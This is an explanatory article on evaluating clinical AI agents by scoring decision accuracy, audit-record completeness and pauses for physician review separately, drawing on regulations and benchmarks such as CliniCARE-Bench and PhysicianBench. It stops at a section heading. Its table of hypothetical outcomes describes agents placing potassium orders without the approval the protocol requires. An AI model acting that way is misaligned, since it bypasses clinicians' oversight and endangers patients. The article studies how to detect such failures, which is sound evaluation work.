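# Evaluating clinical AI agents with separate scores for decisions, audit records and human review

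## What the three measurements are and why they are kept apart

A clinical AI agent is an AI model that works through a medical task in several steps, calling tools such as record searches or order forms. Hospitals increasingly use such agents for documentation, diagnosis and patient monitoring, as Vaidya reported in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (2026). Evaluators usually first check whether an agent reached the right answer. Once the agent can affect a patient's care, they also need to know whether another person can reconstruct what it did, and whether it stopped for a clinician's review when it should have. An agent can do well on any one of these and badly on the others, so evaluators score them separately.

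### One order, three questions

A hypothetical 71-year-old woman is in hospital with heart failure. She takes a diuretic, which makes her kidneys excrete more water and potassium. Her potassium this morning is 3.1 millimoles per litre, below the usual lower limit of about 3.5. Low potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm, so doctors ordinarily replace it. But too much potassium is also dangerous to the heart, and her kidneys are becoming less able to clear any excess. Her estimated filtration rate, a standard measure of kidney function, has dropped from 62 to 28 in two days. In this example, the hospital's protocol prescribes 40 millimoles by mouth for most patients. If the filtration rate is below 30, the protocol halves the dose and requires a physician to approve any replacement.

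Decision accuracy is the share of an agent's attempts whose decision matches the reference verdict, the fixed answer that the evaluators treat as correct. For example, suppose an agent reads the chart and prepares an order for 40 millimoles. If the reference verdict is 20 millimoles with a repeat blood test later in the day, the agent has made the wrong decision.

Suppose the agent writes 20, and a pharmacist looks at the order that afternoon. She may want to know which potassium result the agent read, whether it opened the kidney result, which version of the protocol it followed and who approved the dose. An agent that read the filtration rate and halved the dose leaves the same order on the chart as one that picked the smallest dose on the menu, so she can distinguish them only by checking the audit record. The audit record is everything kept from the attempt that lets another person reconstruct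 what the agent did, on what evidence and under whose authority. Audit completeness is the share of the required events and fields that the record contains.

The protocol also requires a physician's approval here, so the agent, or the software around it, has to pause for review, which means stopping before a consequential step and waiting for a human decision. Pausing at every potassium order would also be a failure, because a physician who has to approve dozens of routine orders will probably check the important one less carefully. Evaluators therefore need two numbers: review recall, the share of needed pauses that the agent made, and review precision, the share of the agent's pauses that were needed.

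Pausing is different from admitting ignorance. The agent may have excellent grounds for a dose of 20 millimoles and still have to wait because the protocol gives the decision to someone else. But if the laboratory had flagged the blood sample as damaged, the right answer might be that nobody can settle the dose until a new sample arrives. That answer is an abstention, and like any other decision, it can match the reference verdict or miss it.

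### What exactly is under test

The model in such an agent opens charts and places orders through a surrounding program, the harness. *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* (Ahn, 2026), a narrative review, describes the usual arrangement. The model emits a structured request, such as a call for the latest potassium result. The harness carries out the request and puts the result into the text that the model reads next. The cycle repeats until the task ends. The harness also stores the state of the task, keeps the logs and defines the agent's permissions.

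Much of what the audit-record and human-review scores measure therefore lies outside the model. With the same model, a harness that saves every request and result will produce a fuller record than one that saves only the final order. A harness can also hold every potassium order until a physician signs it, whatever the model outputs. The scores therefore apply to the whole system, meaning the model, harness, prompts and tools together. Decision accuracy also depends on the whole system, so an accuracy figure reported under the model's name alone can hide the effect of the tools. In a study by Goodell and colleagues that Ahn summarises, task-specific calculators cut the share of incorrect responses on clinical calculations from 88% to 16% for agents built on LLaMA models, and from 64% to 4.8% for agents built on GPT models.

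A run is one execution of one system on one case. Its trace is the logged sequence of tool calls, results and outputs. The trace is usually the largest part of the audit record, but it may lack information a reviewer needs, such as the name of the physician who approved an order.

Agents find their information in the electronic health record, the hospital's digital chart of results, medicines, notes and orders. Many reach it through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard that gives each kind of entry a fixed format and lets software read or write entries by request. Under FHIR, a potassium result is an "Observation" and a drug order is a "MedicationRequest", so testers can see which entries an agent read and which it tried to create. Many tests take their patients from MIMIC-IV, a large de-identified dataset of people treated at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center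 in Boston. Researchers can use it to test agents on records of real hospital stays without touching a live chart. Because the patients' care is already over, these tests can't show how the patients would have fared under the agent's orders.

### Advice and action

Conventional decision-support software, which doctors have used for decades, might warn that a patient's kidneys are failing and leave the physician to write the order. An agent with access to the order form can write the order itself. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) calls the distinction between recommending an action and carrying it out critical. It describes current medical agents as mostly preparing and gathering information, with explicit human approval for high-impact actions.

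Whether software advises or acts affects what needs measuring. When it only advises, a clinician has to act on its output before it can affect the patient, so there is already a pause for human judgment. She also writes her own note, so some record of the reasoning exists even if the software keeps none. An agent that acts has neither the pause nor the record by default, so someone has to build both and check that they work.

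The line between advising and acting is not sharp. An agent that fills in an order and leaves it for a signature is formally advising, but if the physician signs forty such orders in a morning, the agent is close to acting. Ahn proposes grading systems by what they are permitted to do, from choosing among approved calculators to writing orders, messaging patients or changing a treatment plan. Systems with broader permissions would need more evidence and oversight. In the evidence up to mid-2026, Ahn finds support for constrained decision support under human oversight, but none yet for autonomous clinical action.

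### The eight combinations

Each run can pass or fail on each of the three questions, which gives eight possible results. In the table, a pass on the record means that every required field is present, and a pass on the pause means that the agent stopped where the protocol required it to. The table uses the same patient, whose filtration rate is 28. The right dose for this patient is 20 millimoles, and a physician must approve it.

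| Decision | Record | Pause | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Pass | The agent proposes 20 millimoles, logs both blood results and the protocol version, and waits for the physician. |
| Pass | Pass | Fail | The agent logs everything and places the correct order itself, without the approval that the protocol requires. |
| Pass | Fail | Pass | The physician approves the correct dose, but the log does not contain the kidney result that justified halving it. |
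| Pass | Fail | Fail | The correct order goes through without approval, and nobody can tell how the agent arrived at the dose. |
| Fail | Pass | Pass | The agent proposes 40 millimoles and waits; the log lets the physician see that it never opened the kidney result. |
| Fail | Pass | Fail | The agent orders 40 millimoles without approval; the log later lets an investigator find the missed result. |
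| Fail | Fail | Pass | The agent proposes 40 millimoles and waits, but gives the physician no values or sources to check it against. |
| Fail | Fail | Fail | The patient receives 40 millimoles that no clinician approved, and the log cannot explain why. |

A test that looks only at the final order gives the first four rows the same mark, and it gives the last four the same mark too. Yet the fifth row is arguably a smaller worry than the second. In the fifth, the agent was wrong and the error landed in front of a physician with the means to spot it. In the second, the patient got the right dose from an agent that ignores an approval rule, and the next patient may be less lucky. (Whether physicians do spot such errors is a separate empirical matter, and a pause is worth little if they do not.)

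The counts in the eight rows also hold information that the three separate pass rates lack, and a single weighted score would lose even more. Suppose a system passes each question in 90% of runs. Then 90% of runs pass all three if the failures all fall in the same runs, but only 70% do if no run has more than one failure. A hospital would probably care most about the share of runs in which a wrong order goes through without a needed pause, which could be anywhere from zero to 10%. It would be 1% if the failures were independent, but there is little reason to expect that, since an agent that never opened the kidney result will get the dose wrong and also miss the reason to stop.

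Some published results show that an agent can score well on one question without scoring well on another. Ahn reports figures from an oncology agent that Ferber and colleagues tested on 20 fictional cases of gastrointestinal cancer. Of 245 units of response, 223 were clinically correct (91.0%) and six were potentially harmful. Only 194 of the agent's 257 references (75.5%) passed the check for alignment. The two percentages have different denominators, so we cannot tell from them how many correct statements rested on a bad reference. But the 91% alone would mislead a reader about how easily a colleague could check the agent's work.

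### How evaluators came to look past the final answer

The tests used for medical AI came from machine learning, where a model gets a fixed input and gives one response, which is marked correct if it matches a reference answer. This format works well for licensing-exam questions but not for hospital work, because a clinician has to decide what to find out next.

*Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models in clinical decision-making* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to test that part of the job. The researchers drew 2,400 real cases of four common abdominal conditions from the MIMIC database and made language models request examinations, laboratory tests and imaging before committing to a diagnosis. They could then audit the steps as well as the answer, and see that a model had skipped an examination even when its diagnosis was right.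 The models diagnosed less accurately than physicians, did not follow diagnostic or treatment guidelines, and misread laboratory results. Changing the order in which information arrived could change the diagnosis. The models are long obsolete and their scores are a poor guide to present systems, but the study's design has lasted.

By 2026, criticism of scoring only final answers had become common. *How to benchmark medical AI agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues, 2026), a perspective article in *PLOS Medicine*, argues that matching final outputs is insufficient for agents because it misses shortcuts, premature closure (settling on a diagnosis too early), unnecessary tool use and clinically implausible paths to correct answers. The article proposes three dimensions of its own. Action appropriateness is whether the agent takes sensible actions at the right point. Process safety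 is whether it avoids unsafe steps, such as recommending a treatment without checking for contraindications. Resource stewardship is whether it avoids needless tests, referrals and costs.

The article's three dimensions do not match decision, record and pause. The first two concern how well the agent reaches a decision, which evaluators can include in the decision score by withholding credit for a correct answer reached through a prohibited shortcut. The third, stewardship, is not covered by any of the three measurements, so an agent could pass every question in the table and still order an unnecessary scan. None of the article's dimensions covers whether the agent left a usable record or handed over to a clinician. The article is therefore good support for measuring process but only indirect support for dividing the measurements this way.

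More direct support comes from reviews that recommend testing records and handovers. Ahn lists auditability and abstention behaviour alongside task success, choice of tools and human workload. Dinc and Ardic ask for evaluations of escalation behaviour, meaning whether the agent passes a problem to a human when it should. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, a review of agents in kidney care, proposes that safety evaluations count failures to escalate and breakdowns in the handoff between machine and human, as well as the adverse events hospitals already report. These proposals reflect what reviewers and commentators think is worth measuring, but they are not evidence that measuring it makes patients safer.

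The nephrology review recommends judging an agent on process and using outcomes to confirm that judgement, because outcomes such as hospitalisation rates and the decline of kidney function take a long time to observe and depend on many things besides the agent. That seems right for a test that has to finish before deployment, even though patients care about outcomes. The review also argues that a lack of short-term improvement in outcomes should not count against an agent whose process measures have improved. This calls for some caution, because if poor outcomes can never count against a process measure, there is no way to discover that the measure was a bad one.

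Another difficulty is that good clinicians disagree. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues want benchmarks to define acceptable ranges of practice where no single path is correct. *Challenges of Single-Reference Benchmarks for Clinical Reasoning* proposes assessing the quality of the reasoning shown to the clinician, in addition to the usual comparison with a reference decision and patient outcomes, because different lines of reasoning may reasonably lead to different decisions. Both proposals make the record more important, because an evaluator can recognise an unexpected dose as defensible only if the agent recorded its evidence.

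### Records and oversight as duties in their own right

The audit record and the pause for human review help catch wrong decisions, but the law mostly treats them as serving other purposes too. Even a very accurate agent would therefore generally still need them.

In the United States, the audit-control standard in the Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), 45 CFR 164.312(b), requires hospitals, insurers and their contractors to have mechanisms that record and examine activity in any system that contains or uses electronic health information. This requirement applies whether or not the activity was medically correct. It is narrower than the audit record described above because its purpose is security. A log showing that the agent's account opened the chart at 09:14 might well satisfy the rule without giving the pharmacist any information about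 the dose.

The European Union's AI Act goes further for systems that it classes as high-risk. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, expect most clinical AI tools to fall into this class. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to log events automatically. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, including by disregarding or overriding an output and interrupting operation. Under Article 26, as Dennstädt and colleagues explain, hospitals must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to exercise it. Hospitals must also keep the logs, and the Act sets a minimum of six months.

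Their article, published in June 2026, gives August 2026 as the date when these duties become enforceable, but that date has since changed. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists by name, such as emergency patient triage, and the later one applies to AI in products that other EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Hospitals may need the extra time, since an EU study that Dennstädt and colleagues cite found that only 26% of the hospital representatives surveyed felt ready.

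Under American device law, a tool's legal status depends partly on whether a clinician can check its recommendations. Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2016, excludes certain decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must enable a health professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them. The provision helps determine what the Food and Drug Administration regulates as a device, but it imposes no general duty to keep records. A potassium tool that shows the physician both blood results and the relevant line of the protocol arguably meets the review condition. The argument is much weaker for an agent that places the order itself, since no professional reviews anything before the patient gets the dose.

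Professional guidance has begun to draw similar lines. On 13 October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of physicians in the United States, released a framework for agents that perform clinical functions. Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, summarises its four questions:

- What clinical function does the AI perform?
- What evidence shows that it can perform the function, and what happens if it fails?
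- What may it do, and under what conditions?
- Who is responsible for its risks and outcomes?

Decision accuracy helps answer the second question, and a measure of pausing helps answer the third. The record helps answer the fourth. The framework assigns accountability according to each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm, which would be hard to establish after an injury without a record of who knew and approved what. At the end of the month, the AMA released a second framework, on who should bear responsibility for decisions, actions and failures involving clinical AI, as Muoio reported in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (2026). The October 13 framework is not binding, and it contains questions but no metrics or thresholds.

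Its central principle is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance", and it allows oversight to change with the evidence. On that view, a long run of correct potassium orders could justify having the agent pause less often. Abu Dhabi's health regulator published a framework in the same month that also ties a wider clinical scope to stronger evidence, but it requires physician oversight at every level of scope, according to Global Times' *The Department of Health* (2026). The two need not conflict, since oversight can mean a signature on each order or a weekly review of the logs. Under either one, an evaluator needs separate figures for how often the agent was right and how often it stopped when required before anyone can decide whether it should stop less often.

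## Choosing test cases and setting the reference answers

Before choosing cases, evaluators need to write down the agent's job and what it may do without asking. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues want each benchmark to reflect the agent's intended clinical role, with stricter tests for agents that carry out more of the work themselves. For example, testing whether an agent waits for approval is essential if it drafts potassium orders, but there is no point if it only summarises charts, because it has no orders to hold back.

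### Levels of autonomy

The survey *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) sorts medical language models into four levels according to what each system is allowed to do. It then matches each level to the evidence that a developer or hospital should ask for.

| Level | What the system may do | Example | What to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, inform | Explain medicine in general terms, without advice on any patient | Explaining what an MRI is | Accuracy, completeness and readability |
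| L1, transform and aggregate | Extract, structure and summarise information | Listing the medicines in a discharge note | Correct and complete extraction, with statements that trace back to a source |
| L2, decision support | Recommend something for one patient, without calling tools or changing the record | Judging whether this patient should have an MRI | Consistent reasoning, confidence that matches accuracy, abstention, and the rate of unsafe recommendations |
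| L3, supervised agent | Plan, call tools and prepare actions for a clinician to sign | Gathering earlier results and drafting the MRI order | Task success under oversight, correct tool calls, and a traceable record of data, tools and approvals |

Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. An agent that drafts potassium orders is at L3, so it also has to read the chart accurately (L1) and recognise when there is too little evidence for a recommendation (L2).

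Some agents don't fit the scale well. An agent that searches a chart with tools but only gives an opinion exceeds L2, which excludes tool calls, yet it prepares no action for anyone to sign. L3 covers only drafts, and Ye and colleagues treat agents that carry out pre-approved, low-risk steps on their own as a future development, so an agent that already places its own orders is off the scale. It is therefore safer to write down which entries the agent may read, which it may create, and who has to approve them than to rely on the level.

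### Cases that can expose each kind of failure

A case can expose a failure only if a careful agent and a careless one would handle it differently. Suppose a patient has a potassium of 3.1 and a healthy kidney filtration rate of 90. Under the protocol in the earlier example, she gets 40 millimoles and nobody needs to approve it. An agent that never opens the kidney result will get this case right. If the evaluators change only the filtration rate, to 28, the same agent will prescribe double the correct dose and miss the required pause.

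The test should still include the healthy version of the case. Without it, an agent that halves every dose and always asks for approval would look perfect. A case with a filtration rate of exactly 30 is also worth including, because the protocol's rule applies only below 30. A case with a damaged blood sample is worth including too, because the agent should abstain.

Test cases also need to be difficult in ways that test the audit record. If the chart contains a single kidney result, a log entry that reads "kidney function checked" leaves little doubt about which number the agent saw. If the chart contains one result from last week and another from this morning, the pharmacist can't tell from the same entry which one the agent saw. A case with two candidate results, or two versions of the protocol, can therefore separate a complete record from a vague one.

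### What different test environments can show

Some environments simulate the patient. *AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2026) assigns four roles to language models. The model under test plays the doctor, a second answers as the patient, a third supplies examination and test results, and a fourth compares the doctor's final diagnosis with the correct one. The doctor gets 20 exchanges before it has to give a diagnosis. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks*, which reuses the environment, lists 214 cases from medical exam questions, 200 from MIMIC-IV and 120 image-based puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

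This kind of environment can show whether an agent asks for the information it needs. When Schmidgall and colleagues cut the number of exchanges from 20 to 10, GPT-4's accuracy as the doctor fell from 52% to 25% on the exam-based cases. But the score also depends on which model plays the patient. GPT-4 scored 52% when GPT-4 also played the patient, 48% with GPT-3.5 and 46% with Mixtral. With a little over 200 cases, gaps that small could be partly chance, and all of these models are long out of date. Still, anyone who reports a result from simulated patients should name the model used for the patient and keep it fixed. Simulated conversations also can't show whether an agent can find a result in a cluttered chart or fill in an order correctly.

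Virtual record systems test those skills. *MedAgentBench* (2025) describes a test system built on the FHIR standard, with 100 patient profiles, more than 700,000 records and 300 tasks that clinicians wrote. According to *Medmarks* (2026), which describes the benchmark as part of a larger suite, the tasks include adjusting potassium replacement, and the agent has to finish each one within eight rounds. Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues (2026), in *PhysicianBench*, object that most of these tasks are single steps, such as looking up one laboratory value or placing one order. They also object that the scoring checks what the agent intended to do, without confirming that the record changed accordingly. (A second version of MedAgentBench has since added 300 multi-step tasks.)

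Liu and colleagues' own benchmark has 100 longer tasks, averaging 27 tool calls each. The tasks come from real electronic consultations, in which a primary care doctor sends a question to a specialist, who answers from the chart. Liu and colleagues took the records from Stanford's hospital system, then shifted dates, changed demographic details and adjusted some clinical values to protect privacy. A panel of 11 physicians reviewed the tasks and checked whether the altered values kept their clinical meaning. Each task runs on its own test server with one patient's record. When the agent has finished, a script can search the server for the expected result, such as a prescription with the right drug, dose and frequency. The best of the 12 models they tested, GPT-5.5, completed 46% of the tasks in a single attempt.

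A virtual record system accepts orders, so unlike a conversation with a simulated patient, it can catch an agent that places one without permission. Evaluators have to add that test themselves, however. PhysicianBench has 670 checkpoints for data retrieval, clinical reasoning, action and documentation, but no checkpoint type for pausing for review. The simulated record also changes only when the agent writes to it. For example, a patient's potassium will never rise after a dose, so the test can't show whether the agent would notice that it had given too much.

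Some benchmarks combine the two approaches. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) introduces PhysAssistBench, which builds simulated patients from MIMIC-IV cases and gives the agent FHIR record tools. The agent must also handle physicians' requests that leave part of their meaning unstated.

Other tests give the agent read-only access to real, unaltered de-identified records. *FHIR-AgentBench* (2025) describes 2,931 questions from clinicians about MIMIC-IV patients, including some for which the chart has no relevant result. Real charts have gaps and contradictions that invented patients usually lack, so they are useful for testing whether an agent abstains when it should and traces its answers to evidence. However, the agent can't obtain results for tests that nobody ordered at the time.

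Administrative work is the least developed of these settings in the clinical literature. One example is prior authorisation, in which an insurer has to approve a treatment before paying for it. Ye and colleagues place agents that prepare such requests at L3. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 clinical benchmarks and reports that the only one covering administration and insurance claims, HealthAdminBench, scores neither abstention nor whether the agent's statements trace to evidence. Insurers' rules often specify which documents and signatures a request needs, so evaluators could turn them into a checklist for scoring the audit record and the pause for human review, although even a perfect score would be little evidence of clinical judgement.

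### The design of CliniCARE-Bench

Chatrath and colleagues, a team led by researchers at the AI data and evaluation company Scale AI, published CliniCARE-Bench in August 2026. It tests agents on retrospective audit, in which the agent gets access to the record of a patient whose care is over and answers a question about it, such as whether the staff followed the sepsis protocol. Clinicians developed 25 such questions, or scenarios, across 14 medical specialties. The team applied each scenario to 30 MIMIC-IV patients, for a total of 750 cases.

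Each scenario has three main parts. The first is a short query in ordinary clinical language, and it is the only part the agent sees. The second is the set of criteria that decide the correct verdict, with their thresholds, time windows and exceptions. The third lists the evidence a sound answer needs: three to nine database tables, four to eleven findings, and one to four policy documents. Each scenario also has a rubric of required steps and prohibited shortcuts for scoring the investigation. Two clinicians independently checked every scenario and revised its criteria. The team labelled each rule by its source (a published guideline, established clinical knowledge or a choice made for the benchmark) so that readers can see which rules have outside authority.

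The agent uses what the team calls governed tools, which return one patient's data at a time by clinical category, such as laboratory results, medicines or notes. If these tools don't cover something, the agent can make a limited number of direct database queries, which the system logs separately. It can also run calculations in a closed workspace that keeps the commands and their output. Other tools search a library of guidelines and policies shared by all 25 scenarios, so the agent has to work out which document applies. The agent has no web access. The harness logs every call in a form that evaluators can replay, and they can check whether the agent opened the result it cites.

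The agent chooses among four verdicts: Yes, No, Lack of Data and Medically Ambiguous. The last two are for indeterminate cases. Lack of Data means the record is missing something needed for the answer, while Medically Ambiguous means the evidence is there but supports more than one reading. The hospital needs to respond to them differently. In a scenario on medication errors at discharge, for example, the agent compares the patient's home medicines, hospital medicines and discharge list. If there is no discharge list, the verdict is Lack of Data, and someone might be able to find the list. If the list omits a home medicine without explanation, the verdict is Medically Ambiguous, because the record is complete but doesn't show whether a doctor stopped the drug on purpose. More searching won't help, so a clinician has to interpret the record.

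Both indeterminate verdicts are abstentions, not pauses for review in the sense used here, because an audit of past care has no order or prescription to hold back. CliniCARE-Bench is therefore a good model for reference verdicts and evidence lists, but not for measuring human review. Its data also come from a single medical centre, and its free-text notes include only discharge summaries and radiology reports.

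### A worked scenario: kidney injury after a CT scan

In one scenario, the agent must determine whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours after a CT scan. Injury is defined by a rise in creatinine, a muscle waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. The thresholds come from KDIGO (Kidney Disease: Improving Global Outcomes), an international guideline group. The query limits the agent to reporting whether the injury followed the scan, without claiming that the scan or its contrast dye caused it.

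The agent first sets a baseline, using the lowest creatinine from 3 to 12 months before admission. If there is none, it uses the value at admission. If that is also missing and the chart documents chronic kidney disease, it estimates a baseline with a standard equation, assuming a filtration rate of 75. A rise qualifies if any value in the 48 hours after the scan is at least 0.3 milligrams per decilitre above the baseline, or at least 1.5 times the baseline. The 1.5 rule only matters for patients with very low baselines, because above 0.6 the 0.3 rule is always easier to meet.

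The conditions for each verdict are as follows:

- **Yes:** there is a baseline and at least one creatinine value in the window, at least one value qualifies, and the patient is not on chronic dialysis and does not have end-stage kidney disease.
- **No:** there is a baseline and at least two values in the window, none of them qualifies, and the patient has neither chronic dialysis nor kidney disease of stage 4 or worse.
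- **Indeterminate: Lack of Data:** there is no usable baseline, there are fewer than two values in the window, the time of the scan is unclear, or the chart shows no scan at all.
- **Indeterminate: Medically Ambiguous:** the patient is on chronic dialysis or has end-stage disease, so the thresholds don't apply, or earlier creatinine values swing too widely to give a clean baseline.

For a patient whose baseline creatinine is 0.9, a value of 1.2 or more qualifies. If her creatinine is 1.1 at 18 hours after the scan and 1.3 at 40 hours, the verdict is Yes, but an agent that stops at the first value will answer No. If the laboratory had measured only the 1.1, the verdict would be Lack of Data, because her creatinine could have peaked later. If the two values were 1.0 and 1.1, the verdict would be No. The agent also has to count from the time of the scan. If it counts from the time of the order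 and the patient waited ten hours for the scan, it will leave out the last ten hours of results.

Even criteria this detailed have gaps. A patient with stage 4 disease who is not on dialysis, with a steady baseline and two unremarkable values after the scan, fits none of the four verdicts. A patient with a single, clearly raised value meets the conditions for Yes and, on a literal reading, for Lack of Data as well. The published query doesn't mention the two-value minimum, so an agent that answers No from one normal result would be breaking a rule it wasn't given.

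The scenario also differs from KDIGO on timing. The guideline counts a rise of 0.3 only if it happens within 48 hours, whereas the scenario measures the rise from a baseline that may be months old. Suppose a patient's creatinine was 1.0 eight months ago, 1.6 on admission and 1.5 after the scan. Her kidneys were already injured when she arrived and have since improved slightly, yet the reference verdict is Yes. A reference verdict is correct only under its written criteria, so an evaluator who reuses the scenario should read those criteria before calling an agent wrong.

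### How the team set and checked the reference verdicts

Chatrath and colleagues used three AI systems to produce the reference verdicts, because having clinicians work through 750 charts would have been slow and expensive. The systems were Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each run in its maker's own harness. GPT-5.5 is also one of the systems the benchmark ranks. Unlike the agents under test, the labelling systems were given the full criteria. All three gave the same verdict on 556 cases. On 183 they split two to one, and the majority verdict became the reference. They gave three different verdicts on the remaining 11, and clinicians decided only those cases.

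The team then compared the reference verdicts with clinicians' verdicts on a sample of 75 cases, three from each scenario. Five cases had no majority verdict. On the other 70, the clinician agreed with the reference 64 times (91%). Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.87. Clinicians agreed with the reference on all 46 cases where the models were unanimous, but on only 18 of the 24 where the models had split (75%). If the same rate held for all 183 split cases, a clinician would reject about 46 of the reference verdicts, or 6% of the benchmark. That estimate is rough because it rests on 24 cases. But several of the leading systems are within two or three percentage points of each other, so errors on this scale could change their order.

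Two clinicians reviewed every case in a separate sample of 25. They agreed with each other on 80% of the verdicts (kappa 0.69), and each agreed more closely with the reference (kappas of 0.87 and 0.81). The models' labels therefore seem about as good as a clinician's.

That conclusion is weakened because the clinicians gave their verdicts without opening the patients' charts. They read only the scenario's criteria and the three models' reports, which were in random order with the models' names removed. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a fully independent check, and explain that they wanted to save the clinicians' time for medical judgement. But if all three models missed a decisive note, the reviewer would usually miss it too, and the label would pass as correct. Missed evidence made up 24% of the errors that reviewers flagged, and the true share may well be higher for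 this reason.

The shared reports could also explain why the reference agreed with each clinician better than the clinicians agreed with each other. Suppose both reviewers start from the models' majority verdict and each departs from it independently in one case out of ten. Each would agree with the majority 90% of the time, but they would agree with each other only a little over 80% of the time, whether or not the majority was right. Giving some clinicians the chart and the criteria without any model's report would be a stronger check. Even 50 such cases, mostly ones where the models' votes were split, would be informative.

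For a hospital building its own test, the easiest lesson to apply is probably to send every split case to a clinician. Here that would have meant sending 194 cases, about a quarter of the total, instead of 11, and it would have covered all the cases where errors were found in the sample.

### What each case has to carry

To support all three scores, a case needs a reference verdict, a list of the evidence and log events that the record must contain, and a label for whether review is required and at which step. The table gives these for the potassium order and the kidney-injury scenario. The review label for the kidney-injury scenario is invented because CliniCARE-Bench has none.

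| What the case carries | Potassium order, filtration rate 28 | Kidney injury after a CT scan |
|---|---|---|
| Reference verdict | 20 millimoles, with a repeat blood test later in the day | One of the four verdicts |
| Required evidence | This morning's potassium and kidney results; the current protocol | All creatinine values from the baseline to 48 hours after the scan; dialysis status; the time of the scan |
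| Required log events | Each chart search and its result; the draft order; the approval, with the physician's name and the time | Each chart search and its result; the calculation of the threshold; the final report |
| Review label | Required, after the draft and before the order takes effect | Required for a Medically Ambiguous verdict, before the audit result is filed |

Where several answers are acceptable, the reference should be a range, as Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues recommend. PhysicianBench does this for some prescriptions, accepting any dose of a cholesterol drug within the right range.

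The review label has to name the step at which the agent should pause, because a pause is useful only at the right time. If the agent stops before reading the chart, the physician has nothing to approve, and if it stops after the order has taken effect, the patient may already have swallowed the tablets. Evaluators should base the label on the hospital's rules about who may approve what, not on how difficult the case looks. If the rules don't cover a case, a panel of clinicians can set the label, ideally before anyone has seen how the agents behave.

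### Why balanced cases do not give real-world rates

Chatrath and colleagues deliberately sampled patients whose verdicts seemed likely to be Yes, No or Indeterminate, and looked for complications such as conflicting notes and misleading billing codes. Their published results imply that 600 of the 750 cases have a reference verdict of Yes or No, 123 of Lack of Data and 27 of Medically Ambiguous. The correct response is therefore to abstain in one case in five. The team warns that this mix doesn't show how common such cases are in practice.

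Deliberate sampling ensures that the test includes ambiguous cases. If only 2% of a hospital's cases were impossible to settle, a random sample of 30 would contain none of them more than half the time, and the test could not show whether a system abstains when it should. Even with deliberate sampling, there are only 27 ambiguous cases, so each one changes a system's score on that group by almost four percentage points.

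The mix of cases affects any figure that pools different kinds of case. For example, an agent might defer on 60% of the cases that can't be settled and wrongly defer on 10% of those that can. On the 750 benchmark cases, of which 20% can't be settled, it would defer 150 times, and 90 of those deferrals (60%) would be justified. In 1,000 hospital cases, of which 2% can't be settled, it would defer 110 times, and only 12 of those deferrals (11%) would be justified. Clinicians would find about eight in nine of its requests for help unnecessary, even though the agent behaves the same way in both settings.

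Overall accuracy shifts for the same reason, so the 76.1% that the best system scored on CliniCARE-Bench is not a forecast for any hospital. To make a forecast, evaluators need the agent's rate on each kind of case and the share of each kind among the hospital's own patients. The expected rate is then

p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + pₖrₖ,

where p is the share of one kind of case and r is the agent's rate on it. A hospital can estimate the shares by having clinicians label a random sample of its recent cases. The formula also assumes that the benchmark's cases are about as hard as the hospital's cases of the same kind. Since the team went looking for difficult ones, that assumption may fail, and running the agent on the random sample as well is the most direct way to find out.

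## Scoring whether the decisions are correct

Once each case has a reference verdict, evaluators can compute a score after deciding what counts as the agent's decision, what counts as a match with the reference, and whether some errors should count for more than others.

### What counts as the decision

The patient with a potassium of 3.1 and a filtration rate of 28 needs 20 millimoles. The simplest option is to score the agent's final answer, which here is the dose it names. This works for audit questions like those in CliniCARE-Bench, where the agent produces only an answer. It can mislead when the agent places orders, because the agent may report an order of 20 millimoles that never went through or went through twice.

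Evaluators can catch this by scoring the final state of the patient's record. PhysicianBench does this with a script that searches the record for one active order with the right drug and dose. But the script will also pass an agent that mistakenly ordered 40 millimoles and replaced the order with the correct one an hour later, when the patient may already have swallowed the tablets.

Scoring each step would catch that error too. It takes far more work because every step needs its own standard, and good clinicians often reach the same decision through different steps. For long tasks, combining the methods is usually worth the extra work.

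### What counts as a match

When the agent picks from a fixed list, a program can compare its choice with the reference answer. Chatrath and colleagues require the agent's choice of four verdicts to match the reference exactly, give no partial credit, and count a missing or unreadable verdict as wrong. Scoring free text needs more judgement, because "heart attack" should match "acute myocardial infarction", and a list of 12 medicines can partly match the reference.

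The rules for partial matches can greatly affect the score. A referee's report on the first submission of *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) gives an example. The *Nature* study tested MIRA, an agent that takes histories, orders tests and prescribes drugs in a simulated record system. Its medication score gave credit only for drugs listed one by one. The agent was instructed to list every drug, but the physicians in the comparison could write "continue home meds", which is normal practice but received no credit. The agent scored 94.6% and the physicians 5.1%, a gap the referee attributed to following a prompt rather than to clinical skill.

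The referee also objected that the procedure score did not penalize excess orders, so ordering more could raise an agent's score but never lower it. The proposed remedy was to report both precision (the share of the agent's orders that were correct) and recall (the share of all correct orders that the agent placed).

### Weighting errors by harm

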